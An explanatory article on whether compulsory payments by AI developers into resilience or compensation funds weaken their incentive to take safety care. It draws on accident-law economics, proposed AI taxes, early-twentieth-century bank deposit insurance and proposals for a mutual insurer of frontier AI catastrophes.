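# Do payments into resilience funds license AI developers to take more risk?

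## What a resilience levy is and why it might weaken care

A resilience levy is a compulsory payment by AI developers into a fund that helps society prevent, withstand or recover from harm done with AI. The fund might pay engineers to patch a water company's computers, or help a hospital reopen after a cyberattack. Legal scholars, legislators and think tanks have proposed several schemes of roughly this kind since 2024. A common worry is that developers will feel they have already paid for the harm and take less care to avoid it.

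Suppose a developer pays $50 million a year towards cyber defence (all figures here are invented). It has just finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and its testers think attackers would want it. Three more months of work on safeguards would cut the chance of a serious attack from 4% to 2%, but would cost $200 million in lost sales. A serious attack would do $20 billion of damage, so the delay would prevent an expected $400 million of damage, twice what it costs. But the developer considers the share of the damage it would bear itself, through lawsuits and lost customers. If that share is 60%, waiting saves the company an expected $240 million and it delays the release, but if the share is 25%, waiting saves it only $100 million and it releases the model immediately.

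The $50 million is not part of that comparison, because it is due whether or not the developer waits. If this levy makes the developer less careful, it must do so indirectly, by changing the size of the damage, the developer's share of it, or how its decision-makers feel about causing it.

### The terms

Care is what a developer does to make harm less likely or less severe, including testing, safeguards, security and delay. Activity level is how much of the risky activity the developer undertakes, regardless of how carefully. A company that tests every model as thoroughly as before but releases four a year instead of two has kept its care constant and doubled its activity level, which probably raises the expected harm. A licensing effect is a fall in care, or a rise in risky activity, caused by the payment or by what the payment buys.

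Moral hazard is an insurance term for the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. The developer whose share of the loss falls from 60% to 25% is a clear example, and the incentive weakens even if everyone there is well-meaning and attentive.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate people who are harmed, and it is strict when the victim need not show fault. A company with $5 billion in assets cannot pay for $20 billion of damage, so the last $15 billion does not deter it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. This problem is relevant to AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a proposal for strict liability, is based on the premise that a single failure could cause more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb.

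A flat contribution may vary with the payer's size or revenue but not with how careful the payer is, while a risk-rated contribution rises with the estimated risk of the payer's conduct.

### Defences beforehand, compensation afterwards

"Resilience fund" can mean two quite different things, and they act on different numbers in the example.

One kind of fund buys defences before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's policy framework for advanced AI (2026) gives examples: maintenance of the open-source software that critical infrastructure runs on, visiting engineers for water utilities and regional hospitals, and a reserve of spare control equipment for grid operators whose hardware an attack has destroyed. This spending reduces the $20 billion loss, or the chance of it, but leaves the developer's percentage share unchanged.

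A compensation fund affects who bears the $20 billion loss, but not its size. It lowers the developer's share if victims who collect from the fund can no longer sue. If the fund instead pays the hospital within a week and then recovers the money from the developer in court, the developer's share is still 60%, and the only difference is that the hospital is paid sooner.

Whether a fund collects before or after a disaster doesn't determine when it spends the money. It can collect after one disaster and spend on preparing for the next, which is roughly what the best-known proposal for AI does.

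### What people have proposed

That proposal comes from *Building an AI Superfund* (2024) by Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas. He modelled it on Vermont's climate cost-recovery law. Under that law, companies responsible for more than about a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas over some twenty years must pay for a proportional share of the damage to the state, without proof of fault. Vermont plans to spend the money on repair and on adapting to future disasters. For AI, Frazier imagines five years of rising cyberattacks, a meaningful fraction of them traceable to advances in AI. The developers of the models would then have to repay part of the public money spent on recovery.

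Frazier concedes that being able to trace the attacks is "a big assumption", but expects dividing the bill to be easier than it looks because a handful of companies dominate the market. Dividing it by market share may be easy to administer, but it weakens the incentive to be careful. A careful developer would pay for attacks traced to careless rivals, and would save only a fraction of the costs that its own restraint prevents. Frazier would also charge large companies that adopt AI so fast that they cause unemployment, so the scheme is partly about jobs as well as resilience.

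Most of the other plans focus on jobs. *AI for America*, a 2025 roadmap by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an AI Horizon Fund, funded by the leading AI companies, to pay for worker training and for energy and water infrastructure. In the roadmap, "resilience" mostly refers to the electricity grid. Safety is a small part of the plan. The fund could support government agencies that test models for misuse before release, and could pay for research on responsible development. The bill that followed in September 2026, which Kelly announced in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), would set up a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* that new taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies would finance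 worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits.

Other bills in Congress have similar aims. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House proposal to tax major AI companies on either the value of the tokens (small units of data) their models process or their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% and climb with unemployment, and the money would go into creating jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. None of these is a resilience levy, though a legislature could presumably redirect the revenue. The taxes on tokens and revenue are also flat contributions, so a reckless company would pay the same as a scrupulous one with the same sales.

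The plan whose spending comes closest to resilience would be funded by legal settlements rather than a levy. *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman, proposes that state attorneys general and judges direct money from settlements with technology companies into digital literacy, consumer education, independent research and enforcement. Only companies that have settled a case would pay, so the fund's income would depend on past misconduct and vary unpredictably with the results of litigation.

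### Whether any developer pays one now

The United States apparently has no resilience levy on AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that no formal AI tax bill had been introduced in Congress as of May 2026. The bills introduced since then are still proposals. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

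New York comes closest to having a resilience levy. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amends the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reported that the governor had signed it. From 1 January 2027, developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million may not develop, deploy or operate those models in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a "required share". The share is compulsory and falls on the same companies that a resilience levy would target. But it is an oversight fee that covers the cost of administering the act. It pays for an office that reads safety reports and does not fund protections such as firewalls for hospitals.

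The frontier-AI laws of California and Illinois mainly regulate developers' conduct. California's law requires transparency and incident reporting and protects whistleblowers (A&O Shearman, *California adopts landmark AI law*). Illinois's law has similar provisions and adds audits (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists future options ranging from data-centre water fees to a tax on robotaxis, but none is a resilience levy.

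For now, the public pays for its own defences. In October 2026, the British Chancellor put £130 million into AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). Anthropic's framework also separates developers' duties from investment in resilience, and proposes no levy on developers to pay for that investment.

Nobody can yet compare AI developers before and after a resilience levy, so the case for or against a licensing effect has to come from theory and other industries.

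### How payment could weaken care

Return to the developer with the model that attackers would want, and suppose that it bears 60% of the damage and intends to wait.

The fund might compensate victims who would otherwise have sued the developer. If this reduces the developer's share of the losses to 25%, release becomes the profitable choice. Society then takes on an extra $400 million of expected damage so that the developer can keep $200 million of sales, which is moral hazard in the strict sense.

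The fund might instead buy defences that cut the damage from a serious attack from $20 billion to $8 billion. Waiting would then save the developer $96 million, so it again releases without delay. Taking less care because protection has made each failure less harmful is known as risk compensation. With the defences in place, the delay would prevent only $160 million of expected damage in total, less than it costs. Expected damage after release is $320 million (4% of $8 billion), compared with $400 million when the developer waited and the defences were poor, so expected harm has fallen even though the developer takes less care. A drop in care is therefore weak evidence against a levy until someone has also measured what the defences achieved. This calculation assumes that the developer knows how good the defences are. If it overrates them, the world could end up worse off than before.

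A levy might also weaken care by changing managers' attitudes more than the company's finances. Suppose that the developer bears only 25% of the losses, so it would profit from release, but its managers wait anyway because they think it wrong to arm attackers. If the company paid a yearly charge for cyber defence, they could come to see release as something it had paid for rather than as a wrong. The Federation of American Scientists piece describes something similar with fines, which it argues the largest technology companies absorb as a cost of doing business. Its main example is Facebook's $5 billion privacy settlement of 2019, after which the share price rose and regulators later alleged further violations. That shows the penalty was too small to deter, but not that paying it made anyone at Facebook feel entitled to carry on, which would have to happen for a levy to weaken care in this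 way.

Payment could also make managers feel they have earned moral credit. Those who have given generously to public defence may feel that they have done their part, and be less strict with themselves when they face a difficult release decision. This explanation fits a voluntary gift better than a levy, since few people feel virtuous about paying a tax, though managers whose company had campaigned for the levy might.

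Last, the payment could displace liability. Developers might accept a levy on condition that the legislature limits lawsuits, and their share of the damage would then fall even if the fund never paid a victim. Legislators are already considering similar bargains that require disclosure instead of payment. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some suits over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A legislature could easily add a payment to those conditions. But it can also regulate developers without limiting their liability. New York's act leaves all existing legal remedies in place, and Anthropic recommends that compliance with a federal regime should not in itself bring immunity.

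### The free licence today

Supporters of a levy have a good answer to much of this, which is that developers arguably already have a licence to do harm. A developer that bears none of the $20 billion saves nothing by waiting, so it has no incentive for the levy to weaken and releases the model with or without the levy. Frazier starts from this position, describing AI companies as knowingly causing costly problems "borne by society". The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) includes a tax aimed at AI's specific harms among Congress's options, which makes sense only if somebody other than the developers currently pays for those harms.

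The reply is especially strong against the worry about defences. If British taxpayers pay to protect British hospitals, a developer benefits from the reduced damage without paying, and any risk compensation will occur with or without a levy. Charging the developer for the same defences changes who pays but does not make it more tempted to take risks. Only defences that would not exist without the levy can reduce care further, and those defences also do some good.

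The argument is weaker where developers do face consequences. They can be sued under ordinary law, they can lose customers, and some of their staff would refuse to ship a dangerous product. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill suggests that it takes the threat of lawsuits seriously, although a company might want protection just to avoid legal costs. Regulatory fines matter less. New York's act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is trivial beside a $200 million delay.

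A levy can be better than nothing without making developers more careful. A flat contribution would correct an unfairness by making developers pay for some of the protection that their products make necessary, but it would still give the company in the example no reason to wait. A levy might weaken care that comes from fear of loss or from conscience, so the potential harm depends on how much of developers' present care rests on those motives. A company that runs tests only because a regulator requires them will keep running them after it pays the levy.

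## How different levies change what a developer spends on safety

The economic theory of accidents shows why a charge that is due either way drops out of a developer's decision, and what kind of charge would not. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, starts with someone who chooses how much to spend on safety. Suppose it is a firm, and call that spending x. The chance of an incident is p(x), which falls as spending rises, steeply at first and then more slowly. If an incident happens, the firm expects to pay damages D. With a levy T added, the firm picks the x that minimises

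x + p(x)D + T

The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)H, where H is the total harm, whoever bears it. The formula omits the levy because paying it only moves money from the firm to the fund. This leaves aside what the fund buys with the money.

### Why a fixed levy cancels out

Suppose the firm is considering whether to raise its spending from x₁ to x₂. It gains if x₂ + p(x₂)D + T is less than x₁ + p(x₁)D + T. A fixed T is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

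x₂ − x₁ < [p(x₁) − p(x₂)]D

The firm keeps spending on safety until one more dollar would reduce expected damages by exactly one dollar, which is where −p′(x)D = 1. The levy T is a constant, so its derivative is zero and it doesn't change where the firm stops. This holds for a levy of any size, as long as the firm stays in business and can afford both the levy and the safety work.

The best level of safety spending for society is where −p′(x)H = 1. If courts made the firm pay for all the harm, D would equal H and the firm would choose that level without any levy. In practice D is usually smaller. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, gives the main reasons: victims may be unable to trace the harm to whoever caused it, each victim's harm may be too small to be worth a lawsuit, and the firm may not have enough assets to pay. A firm that expects to pay for only part of the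 harm spends too little on safety, and a fixed levy doesn't change how much it spends.

### Four results from one example

In this invented example, an incident does $2,000 million of harm and the firm expects to pay 40% of it, or $800 million. It can spend $0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 million on safety. The table gives the firm's total expected cost in millions of dollars under four arrangements, with the lowest figure in each column in bold.

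| Safety spending | Chance of an incident | Liability only | Liability plus flat levy of 50 | Flat levy of 50, no liability | Liability plus levy on uncovered harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80 | 130 | **50** | 200 |
| 20 | 6% | **68** | **118** | 70 | 140 |
| 40 | 4% | 72 | 122 | 90 | **120** |
| 60 | 3.2% | 85.6 | 135.6 | 110 | 124 |
| 80 | 2.8% | 102.4 | 152.4 | 130 | 136 |

With liability only, the firm spends $20 million on safety. Another $20 million would cut the chance of an incident by two percentage points, but this would save the firm only $16 million in expected damages, so the firm doesn't spend it. That extra spending would save society $40 million. The best level of safety spending for society is therefore $40 million, where safety spending and expected harm add up to $120 million.

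The flat levy adds 50 to every row, and the firm still spends $20 million.

If the levy replaces liability, safety spending no longer saves the firm money, so the firm spends nothing on safety. The chance of an incident rises to 10%, and society's total cost rises from $140 million to $200 million. The firm's own costs fall from $68 million to $50 million, so a developer may offer to pay into a fund in exchange for immunity simply because it saves money.

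The effect of partial replacement is harder to predict. The first $20 million of safety spending cuts the chance of an incident by four percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the firm expects to bear more than 25% of the harm, or $500 million. Lowering the firm's share from 40% to 30% would not change its safety spending in this example, but lowering it to 20% would end that spending. A real firm can adjust its spending in steps smaller than $20 million, so it would probably cut back more gradually.

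In the last column, the levy equals the chance of an incident times the $1,200 million of harm that liability does not cover. The firm owes $72 million if it spends $20 million on safety, but only $48 million if it spends $40 million. The extra $20 million of spending saves it $24 million in levy and $16 million in damages, so it spends the $40 million. In symbols, T is now p(x)(H − D), and the firm's total cost becomes x + p(x)H, the same sum that society wants to minimise. The firm pays slightly less than it did under the flat levy, which did not change its safety spending. A levy's effect on that spending depends on how much of the levy the firm can avoid by being careful.

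### Taxing a harm at its expected cost

The levy in the last column is based on the Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. In 1920, Pigou argued that markets go wrong when an activity such as running a smoky factory imposes costs on people who have no part in the transaction (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). A tax equal to those costs makes the factory's owner take them into account.

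Where liability already covers part of the harm, the tax should cover only the rest. Suppose the fund charged the firm in the example for the whole expected harm on top of its existing liability. The firm would then face $2,800 million for every incident that does $2,000 million of damage, and would spend $60 million on safety, but the last $20 million would prevent only $16 million of expected harm. Shavell concludes in the 2010 paper that the best combination makes full use of liability and sets the tax at the expected harm that liability does not cover.

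The official's estimate of the harm doesn't need to be very precise. In the example, an official who thought the uncovered harm was $600 million instead of $1,200 million would still get the firm to spend $40 million, although the example tolerates unusually large errors because its spending levels are far apart. But the levy has to fall when the firm takes more care. If the official could not tell a firm that spends $20 million from one that spends $40 million, and charged both $72 million, the levy would again be a fixed cost and the firm would go back to spending $20 million. It is far from certain that anyone could measure that difference for an AI developer.

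This is also Shavell's main argument for preferring liability. To set the right tax on an oil tanker, the state would have to know how strong its hull is, how well its crew is trained and whether a pilot boat accompanies it into port. To impose liability, the state only has to measure the damage after a spill. Shavell thinks taxes suit air pollution better than liability does, since a unit of a pollutant does much the same harm whoever emits it, and victims would struggle to prove who did.

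Charging for measured risk also gives firms a reason to hide it. Fullerton (1996), in *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?*, describes how the driver of a tanker full of liquid waste can dump it by pulling into a truck wash, turning on the sprays and opening the drain. An AI developer whose levy rose with every dangerous capability it reported might put less effort into looking for such capabilities.

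A government can also subsidize safety spending instead of taxing risk. In *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research and escalating penalties for companies that don't comply. If a credit covered half the safety costs of the firm in the example, the firm would spend $40 million on safety, including $20 million of public money. So even a flat levy could increase safety spending if the fund spent the proceeds on such credits. However, a credit pays for whatever a company can label as safety, and Eyal and Arbel themselves complain of "safety-washing".

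### Taxes on revenue, tokens and computing power

Most AI taxes under discussion would charge developers according to how much business they do. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, define a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model, collected at the point of sale. They also consider taxing computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations a model performs. A token tax would not make developers more careful, but its purpose is to protect public revenue and living standards as AI displaces workers. A legislature that wanted to finance a resilience fund might well choose the same tax, since tokens and revenue are easier to measure than risk.

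A developer can reduce a token tax by selling less or by making its model's answers shorter. It can reduce a tax on computing power by training smaller models or finding more efficient methods. Spending three more months on safeguards would not reduce either bill, except by delaying sales. Petrol taxes have the same limitation. They give people a reason to drive less but, as Fullerton points out, no reason to repair a car's pollution controls.

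The legal scholar Gabriel Weil applies this objection to AI in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. Weil used to advocate a carbon tax, and still favors one for the climate because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage. Two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on how much work their developers put into safety, but a tax on size would charge both developers the same amount. Weil would prefer a tax on "misalignment", roughly a model's failure to behave as its developers and society intend, and thinks liability can work as one.

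The United States has built funds in this way before, taxing chemicals and petroleum to pay for cleaning up toxic waste sites, oil spills and leaking underground tanks. It set each tax rate, usually below 1%, to raise a chosen sum for a trust fund. The taxes probably did collect from the industries responsible, but Fullerton judged that they did nothing to discourage contamination, because a company owed the same tax on its chemicals whether it disposed of the waste safely or dumped it. Fullerton inferred this from the design of the taxes and did not measure what companies did with their waste. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes the same criticism of the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity. The government based these fees on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by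 running it more safely.

Taxes on activity still have some value, because doing less of a dangerous thing reduces the expected harm. In the version of Shavell's 2010 model where firms pay a tax on activity but cannot be sued, they take no precautions, because the tax gives them no reason to. It does reduce their activity to the right level given that lack of care. When Shavell adds liability, firms take whatever care it induces, and the tax again affects only how much they do.

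Suppose the figures in the table apply to each model the firm releases, and that a model's benefit to society equals what it earns. With liability only, each release costs the firm $68 million and society as a whole $140 million. The firm will therefore release a model that earns $100 million, which leaves society $40 million worse off. A levy of $72 million per model would make the firm bear the full $140 million, so it would not release that model. But it would still spend only $20 million on the safety of any model it did release.

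But the same levy would also stop a model that earns $130 million. If the firm spent $40 million on safety, that model would cost society $120 million and be worth releasing. A levy that fell as the firm spent more on safety would get the model released safely. In *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry*, Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf estimated this kind of loss for pollution. Under assumptions they considered plausible, and starting from no existing tax, taxing an industry's output raised welfare less than half as much as taxing its emissions. The proportion for AI could be quite different, but the reason for the loss is the same.

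A levy on activity makes more sense where firms are liable only for negligence. The analysis so far has assumed that the firm pays its share of the damage however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires $40 million of spending on care, the firm can spend that much and owe nothing, which is cheaper than spending $20 million and expecting to pay $48 million in damages. It then takes the right amount of care but ignores the remaining 4% chance of an incident. Shavell's survey shows that such firms do too much of the risky activity. A fixed levy of $80 million per model, equal to the remaining expected harm, would correct that without changing how much they spend on care. This depends on courts knowing the right amount of care, which they may not for a new kind of AI model.

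A levy on usage can even slightly reduce a developer's spending on safety. A developer pays for much of its safety work once per model, and the benefit grows with the number of people who use that model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a provider that sells access to competing businesses. It covers everyday failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes. When the cost per token rises, the provider's total investment in safety falls or stays the same. Tsoy doesn't analyse a token tax, but it would presumably have the same effect as any other cost per token. The provider invests more in safety when it charges fixed subscription fees, which don't affect usage, than when it charges per token.

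This effect is probably small at the tax rates now under discussion. If a tax reduced use of the firm's model by 10%, and the harm from an incident fell in proportion, the firm in the example would still spend $20 million on safety. If use fell by 40%, the firm would expect to pay $480 million after an incident and would stop spending on safety. Expected harm would then be $120 million, the same as before the tax, because the smaller harm from each incident would offset the higher chance of one.

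A tax on profit also doesn't change how much a firm spends on safety, provided the firm can deduct both that spending and damages. The tax then reduces the cost of safety and the savings from it by the same proportion, so the most profitable level of spending stays the same.

### When a fixed levy does change care

The model assumes that a firm can always find the money for safety spending that pays for itself, but a start-up may not be able to. Suppose a start-up has $60 million in cash and cannot borrow, although its shares are worth far more than that. A $50 million levy would leave it with $10 million, so it could not spend the $20 million it would otherwise have spent on safety. Governments could largely avoid this by collecting the levy later or exempting small firms, as New York does with its oversight fee.

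A levy can also weaken the safety incentive of a firm that is already close to being judgment-proof. For example, a firm with $510 million in total assets might stand to lose all of them after an incident. If spending $20 million on safety cuts the chance of that by four percentage points, the work is worth $20.4 million to the firm, slightly more than it costs. Once the firm has paid a $50 million levy, it has only $460 million to lose, so the same work is worth $18.4 million, less than it costs. But Shavell notes that a firm can often afford a tax on expected harm even when it could never pay for the harm itself. If the levy fell as the firm took more care, it could replace some of the missing incentive.

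A levy will cause some firms to close or never start. A fixed levy of $50 million matters little to a very large company but would put one that expects to make $40 million out of business. Paperwork also burdens small companies more. Fullerton cites British evidence from 1986–87 that the cost of complying with value-added tax was a smaller share of the tax base for larger businesses. Faivre and Cen are more optimistic about taxes, because even small firms already know how to file them, while specialised AI rules might require them to hire a compliance team. The two views are compatible, because a new tax can be hard on small firms and still be easier for them than specialised rules.

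These closures could improve or worsen safety. Customers might move to larger developers, which have more to lose in court, or to cheaper ones that care less about safety. In Tsoy's model, competition between the businesses that use an AI model pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But competition also shrinks the profits that pay for this investment, so losing a few competitors can raise or lower total investment in safety.

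Finally, a developer might learn something from the size of the levy. If the government charges $1 million a year for a risk that the company's managers had thought serious, they may conclude that officials are not very worried and that regulators and courts will be lenient. They would then lower their estimate of D. They would probably learn less about p, since a developer usually knows more than the government about how dangerous its models are.

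In all these cases the payment changes something besides the amount the developer owes, such as the cash available for safety, the assets at stake or the damages that managers expect. In this model a flat payment alone does not lead a developer to take more risk. If a developer makes a flat payment and then becomes less careful, something else must also have changed, possibly its managers' sense of moral obligation, which the model leaves out.

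## When the fund covers the developer's losses

Unlike a flat payment, a fund that pays claims reduces the damages a firm expects to pay. The firm in the table expects to pay $800 million after an incident, so it spends $20 million on safety, which cuts the chance of an incident from 10% to 6%. Suppose it joins four identical rivals in a pool that pays all claims against its members and splits the bill equally among the five. The firm now pays only $160 million after an incident of its own. Its $20 million of safety work now saves it $6.4 million in expected damages instead of $32 million, so it stops doing the work.

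The other four make the same calculation and stop their safety work too. Each firm now has a 10% chance of an $800 million claim, and its share of the pool's expected bill is $80 million. Before the pool, each spent $20 million on safety and expected to pay $48 million in damages, or $68 million in all. Every member is now $12 million worse off, yet none can gain by resuming safety work alone. A firm that did so would pay the full $20 million, and $25.6 million of the $32 million saving would go to its rivals.

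This pool bills its members after an incident. If they paid a fixed levy instead and the state covered any shortfall, a firm would pay none of its own damages and have even less reason to be careful.

### Why rivals might watch each other

When one member of the pool drops its safety work, each of the other four loses $6.4 million, for a total of $25.6 million. They would therefore pay a few million for inspectors and for the power to penalise a member that fails an inspection. If the inspectors cost $10 million, no single firm would hire them, but the four would gain by sharing the cost. In a pool of 100 firms, one member's carelessness would cost each of the others only $320,000, so no firm would watch a particular rival, but a central inspector would still be worth the money.

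Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so a pool would realistically be small. Its members would understand one another's technology better than most outside inspectors would, but they might not want to show their own to competitors. Firms that must help pay for a rival's catastrophe have a stake in the rival's safety, and a proposal for joint liability described on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) relies on this motive.

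A pool can also set a deductible, which makes each member pay the first part of its own loss. With a $450 million deductible, the firm would pay that plus a fifth of the remaining $350 million, or $520 million in total. The safety work would then save it $20.8 million, just enough to be worth doing. But the deductible has to be more than half the claim, so the firm gives up most of the protection it joined the pool for.

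### When American banks insured their depositors

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws creating funds to repay depositors when a member bank failed. Each member bank paid a yearly assessment, typically a tiny fraction of its deposits minus its capital, and could owe more, up to a limit, in an emergency. The states did not guarantee the funds. A bank with more capital paid slightly less, but a bank that made reckless loans paid the same as a cautious one with the same deposits and capital.

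*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) used these funds to test whether insurance makes banks take more risk. Only state-chartered banks could join. Federally chartered national banks often did business in the same places without insurance, and neighbouring states had both kinds of bank but no insurance. If a farming boom had lifted every bank in Nebraska, its national banks would have grown too. If looser state rules had helped state banks everywhere, those across the border would also have grown faster. The study attributes to insurance only the change that remains after allowing for both. It uses data on about 9,000 state banks and 1,900 national banks between 1900 and 1920.

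Insurance raised a member bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by about 25% relative to these comparisons. Small and newly founded banks gained the most, probably because depositors would otherwise have been wary of them. National banks in the same states lost about 14% of their deposits. Insured banks lent out more of their assets, held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. Depositors had previously avoided banks that looked unsound, but they seem to have stopped checking once a fund insured their deposits.

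The banks were in effect betting on crop prices, which almost doubled between 1914 and 1919. Deposits flowed most strongly into insured banks in the counties that gained most from the boom. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insured systems collapsed, and depositors lost money despite the insurance.

The timing supports the view that insurance caused the change. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909, but insurance did not take effect in practice until Nebraska passed a new law in 1911 and South Dakota put one into force in 1916. State banks in both states pulled ahead only after the funds began to operate. However, Calomiris and Jaremski also report a smaller study by Aldunate (2015), which used a similar method on three pairs of states and found faster deposit growth but no effect on risk-taking or bank failures. That study covered only one year before and one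 year after each fund began, and Calomiris and Jaremski suspect it was too small to detect the effect. Their sample is much larger and covers more years, so their result deserves more weight.

The banking case still doesn't transfer directly to AI. Bank depositors could choose where to put their money, but a hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack probably never chose the model involved. The nearest equivalents to depositors are a developer's business customers and lenders, who might ask fewer questions about safety if a fund would cover their losses.

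The bank funds also had far more members than an AI fund would, so each bank had little reason to watch the others. The larger banks opposed the laws because they did not want to pay for risky farm loans, and several large state banks switched to a national charter rather than join. In Kansas, where membership was voluntary, at least 35% of eligible banks stayed out, and insurance changed members' behaviour less than it did in Nebraska and South Dakota. A compulsory levy would make it harder for careful AI developers to leave, but they would then subsidise the careless ones.

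The banks began paying and gained protection at the same time, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. But the payments were tiny and nearly flat, which makes the protection a much more likely cause.

### How an insurer can make firms safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurance can make firms either more or less careful. If a firm would already take the right amount of care without insurance, insurance can only make matters worse. But if other pressures have pushed care too low, an insurer trying to limit its own losses may raise care by more than moral hazard lowers it. The result depends on how distorted the firm's incentives were before it was insured and how well the insurer controls the risk.

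Trout's main distortions, and what an insurer might do about each, are as follows.

| Distortion | Why care falls short | What an insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assets | A firm cannot lose more than it owns | Charge in advance for losses the firm could never repay |
| Race for market share | Releasing a product early pays better than preventing a rare disaster | Insist on minimum safeguards, whichever firm wins |
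| Shared benefits of research | Rivals can copy safety research without paying for it | Fund research that reduces claims from all its customers |
| Shared reputation | One firm's disaster damages the whole industry | Hold every firm to a common standard |
| Hidden product risks | Customers cannot tell which product is safe | Inspect and certify products |
| Financial distress | Running out of money seems a nearer threat than a lawsuit | Require safeguards even when money is short |
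| Expected government help | Taxpayers may pay for part of the disaster | Take on some of that cost and charge for it |
| Overconfidence and short horizons | Founders underrate rare disasters, and managers may leave before one happens | Turn a distant loss into a yearly bill |

An insurer can control risk by setting deductibles, charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, and refusing to insure those without particular safeguards. It can also teach customers safer practices and refuse to pay after gross negligence. Insurers sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. American car insurers did both, developing crashworthiness ratings and campaigning for compulsory airbags.

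Trout cites two studies of car insurance that show how much the insurer's effort can matter. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that drivers took more risks once they had insurance. Jin and Vasserman (2021) found that drivers became 30% safer when they let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so monitoring might work less well on reluctant drivers or reluctant AI companies.

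Insurers can also reduce their losses without preventing any harm. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that after some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout proposes requiring more disclosure and making developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, which would reduce the benefit of hiding negligence.

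### The case for insuring AI catastrophes

For frontier AI, Trout sees little need for insurers to oversee everyday failures such as bad advice from a chatbot, because customers already punish those. He thinks insurers' oversight could help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders. He had expected developers' limited assets to be the main problem in such cases, but changed his mind after looking at the companies' finances. He tested whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it, while several start-ups probably could not. These results rest on finances from 2025, which date quickly in such a fast-growing industry.

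Trout thinks the race for market share, the copying of safety research, the industry's shared reputation and the founders' overconfidence matter more. As evidence that companies neglect rare disasters, he cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is reasonable evidence of neglect, but it does not show how much an insurer would help, and Trout does not try to estimate this. Moral hazard could therefore still outweigh the benefit.

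Trout also does not expect the market to provide this insurance on its own. Overconfident companies tend to buy too little insurance, and existing policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure. The richest companies can use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. But a captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent, and it does nothing about dangers the whole industry shares.

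As a remedy, Trout prefers a narrow legal mandate. The leading developers would have to carry insurance against catastrophes but not against routine losses, and could not use pure captives. The law would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. No competing insurer would then benefit from its safety research. He considers a broad, shallow and permissive mandate worse.

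### A mutual insurer for AI developers

A mutual is similar to the pool of five firms, but it also has inspectors. Trout describes a non-profit insurer in which AI companies would pay according to their risk and level of activity, and would agree on safety standards. Each company would help elect the board, but none would control it. American insurance law already gives this kind of insurer some protection from competition law, although the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. If the companies failed to form a mutual, the government could make insurance compulsory and more or less force existing insurers to provide it jointly.

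Trout returned to the idea in September 2026 with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published by Lawfare. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped for AI cases, and that most cases end in settlements written by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. Their proposed mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research, with the members' own money at stake.

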